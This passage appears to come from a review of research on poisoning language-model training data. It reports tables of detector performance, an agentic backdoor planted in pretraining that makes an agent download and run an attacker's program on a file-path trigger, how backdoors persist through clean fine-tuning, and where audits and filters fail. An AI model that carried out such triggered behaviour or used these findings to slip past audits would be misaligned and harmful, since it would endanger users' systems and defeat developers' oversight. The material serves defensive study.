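| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
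| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on labelled poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing had a clearer effect, at least halving the rate for three targets, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. The classifier also had a clearer effect, stopping the Stalin attack completely. It had trained on labelled samples of all four attacks, which a real defender would not have. Even so, it identified a sample's source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five sources.

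The informed judge was given the target, the method and examples of what to look for. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the samples, no more than the judges' false alarm rates on clean data. While preparing the data, the researchers had used the same language model, also with an explanation of the attack, to discard every sample in which it detected the preference. The low rates are therefore less surprising, since the remaining samples had already passed a similar test.

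The defences did work in some tests. The simpler word-frequency filter and the uninformed judge each caught every sample of a standard backdoor attack that inserts an odd word. In another test, an informed judge removed all 1,035 samples that carried a hidden code and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

### No clean majority

The data sets in these tests were entirely poisoned unless the researchers stated otherwise. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all look for a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority, so their failure here is weak evidence of how they would handle a data set that was 1% poisoned. The failures of the informed judge and the labelled classifier are more informative, because neither needs a clean majority.

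The poisoned share also determined how well the attack worked. A data set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples was about as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean samples, since both were 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. The presence of a trigger may explain the difference. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which the model also learns to answer from clean samples. Clean samples have much less influence on its response to a trigger they never contain.

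Someone who posts text on the web is unlikely to control 40% of a fine-tuning set, but a company that sells such sets could control all of one. Draganov and colleagues also tested a version in which a mention of Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. Half of the data in this version was clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack.

### Persistence through clean training

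After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on more carefully chosen data, and this fine-tuning might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three further stages to make them agents that write computer commands. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

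They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some users' computers. For each test prompt, they sampled 32 responses and counted the attack as successful if any of them contained the command. The table also shows the success rate for single responses:

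| Parameters | File path, any of 32 | File path, single response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 responses contains the command can make a weak backdoor look strong. If each response had an independent 2% chance of containing the command, the success rate would be 48%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The attack using the file-path trigger on the largest model was strong by either measure.

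Clean training barely weakened the backdoor. The rate at which at least one of 32 responses contained the command was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

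This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker would have to plant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, which together contain slightly more text than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The researchers did not report testing the file-path trigger with so few documents.

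Graf and colleagues found that the poison persisted much less. The text they planted had no trigger and favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poisoned text, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4. The larger model therefore retained less of the poison, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more.

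The absence of a trigger may explain this, because clean fine-tuning can correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. The form of the text may also matter. Hu and colleagues had much less success with poison written as sample conversations (3.2% for the file-path trigger in the largest model) than with ordinary technical prose, and Graf and colleagues mostly planted short questions and answers. No experiment has separated these explanations.

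### Provenance records

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, so a developer can judge text by its source instead of its appearance. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments when extracting text from web pages, giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot additions. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous text. Neither team tested how much these measures would help.

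The measurements by Graf and colleagues offer some indirect support. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, so removing comments would block this route while leaving most pages untouched. Lukas and Kerschbaum's work on image models also offers evidence, since they repaired backdoored models using a small amount of data from trusted sources.

But a record of the source does not guarantee that the content is safe. An attacker can buy an expired web address or edit a Wikipedia page, and the recorded source stays the same. For data written by another language model, as in Phantom Transfer, the record would also have to include the instructions given to that model, which a dishonest supplier could leave out. Provenance may be more useful after someone discovers an attack, because the developer can then find and delete everything else from the same source.

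### Auditing the trained model

An audit examines the finished model instead of its training data. Draganov and colleagues tested three kinds of audit on models with a hidden preference for Reagan. In the simplest, they asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, and had another language model judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean one. Having the models complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. Petri, an automated auditor that questions a model at length, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

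The first two methods did much worse on the version with a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it by chance, so the model behaves normally.

Some auditing tools try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Language models tend to memorise poisoned text and sometimes reproduce it when generating without a prompt, and one scanner relies on this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts had any connection to the backdoor. The paper's own score, based on the model's internal activity, ranked that text second, behind a meaningless string of digits. The text would not have activated the backdoor, but an auditor could have used it as a clue to the trigger.

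Other tools learn to recognise poisoned models or responses from examples of known attacks. Al Mamun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, which inspects the parameters of LoRA add-ons. It correctly flagged add-ons poisoned by standard attacks but classified all ten of the team's own poisoned add-ons as clean, even though the team had included similar examples in the tool's training data. Two detectors based on a model's internal activity were at least 98% accurate on standard backdoors but at most 13% accurate on the refusal attack. Like many data filters, these tools work best on attacks that resemble the ones their developers expected.

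Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do any damage. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions, or require a person to approve risky commands. These measures do not require finding the poisoned text or the trigger, but the researchers did not measure how many attacks they would stop. They also would not help against a model that only gives biased answers.

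### Filtering by topic

Filtering has worked better when developers knew which subject they wanted to remove. Draganov and colleagues cite studies by O'Brien and co-authors (2025) and Tice and co-authors (2026) as evidence that filtering pretraining data can steer a model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

Finding documents about a particular subject is easier than finding poison, because a document's text shows its subject but often not its origin. Developers can train a classifier on examples labelled by people and measure its errors, so they do not need to learn what is normal from contaminated data. Most authors also do not try to hide their subject. The classifier may still delete harmless text, but the developer knows what kind of text is at risk.

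A topic filter can stop only attacks that have to mention the topic. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom, but models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference for the target.

Rewriting the text has similar limits. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training data to improve it. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned passages, it removed the signal from unnatural text, such as the gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies and products survived. A topic filter could remove those claims only by deleting other text on the same subjects, and a developer who wants a model to answer questions about aircraft cannot delete everything that mentions Boeing.
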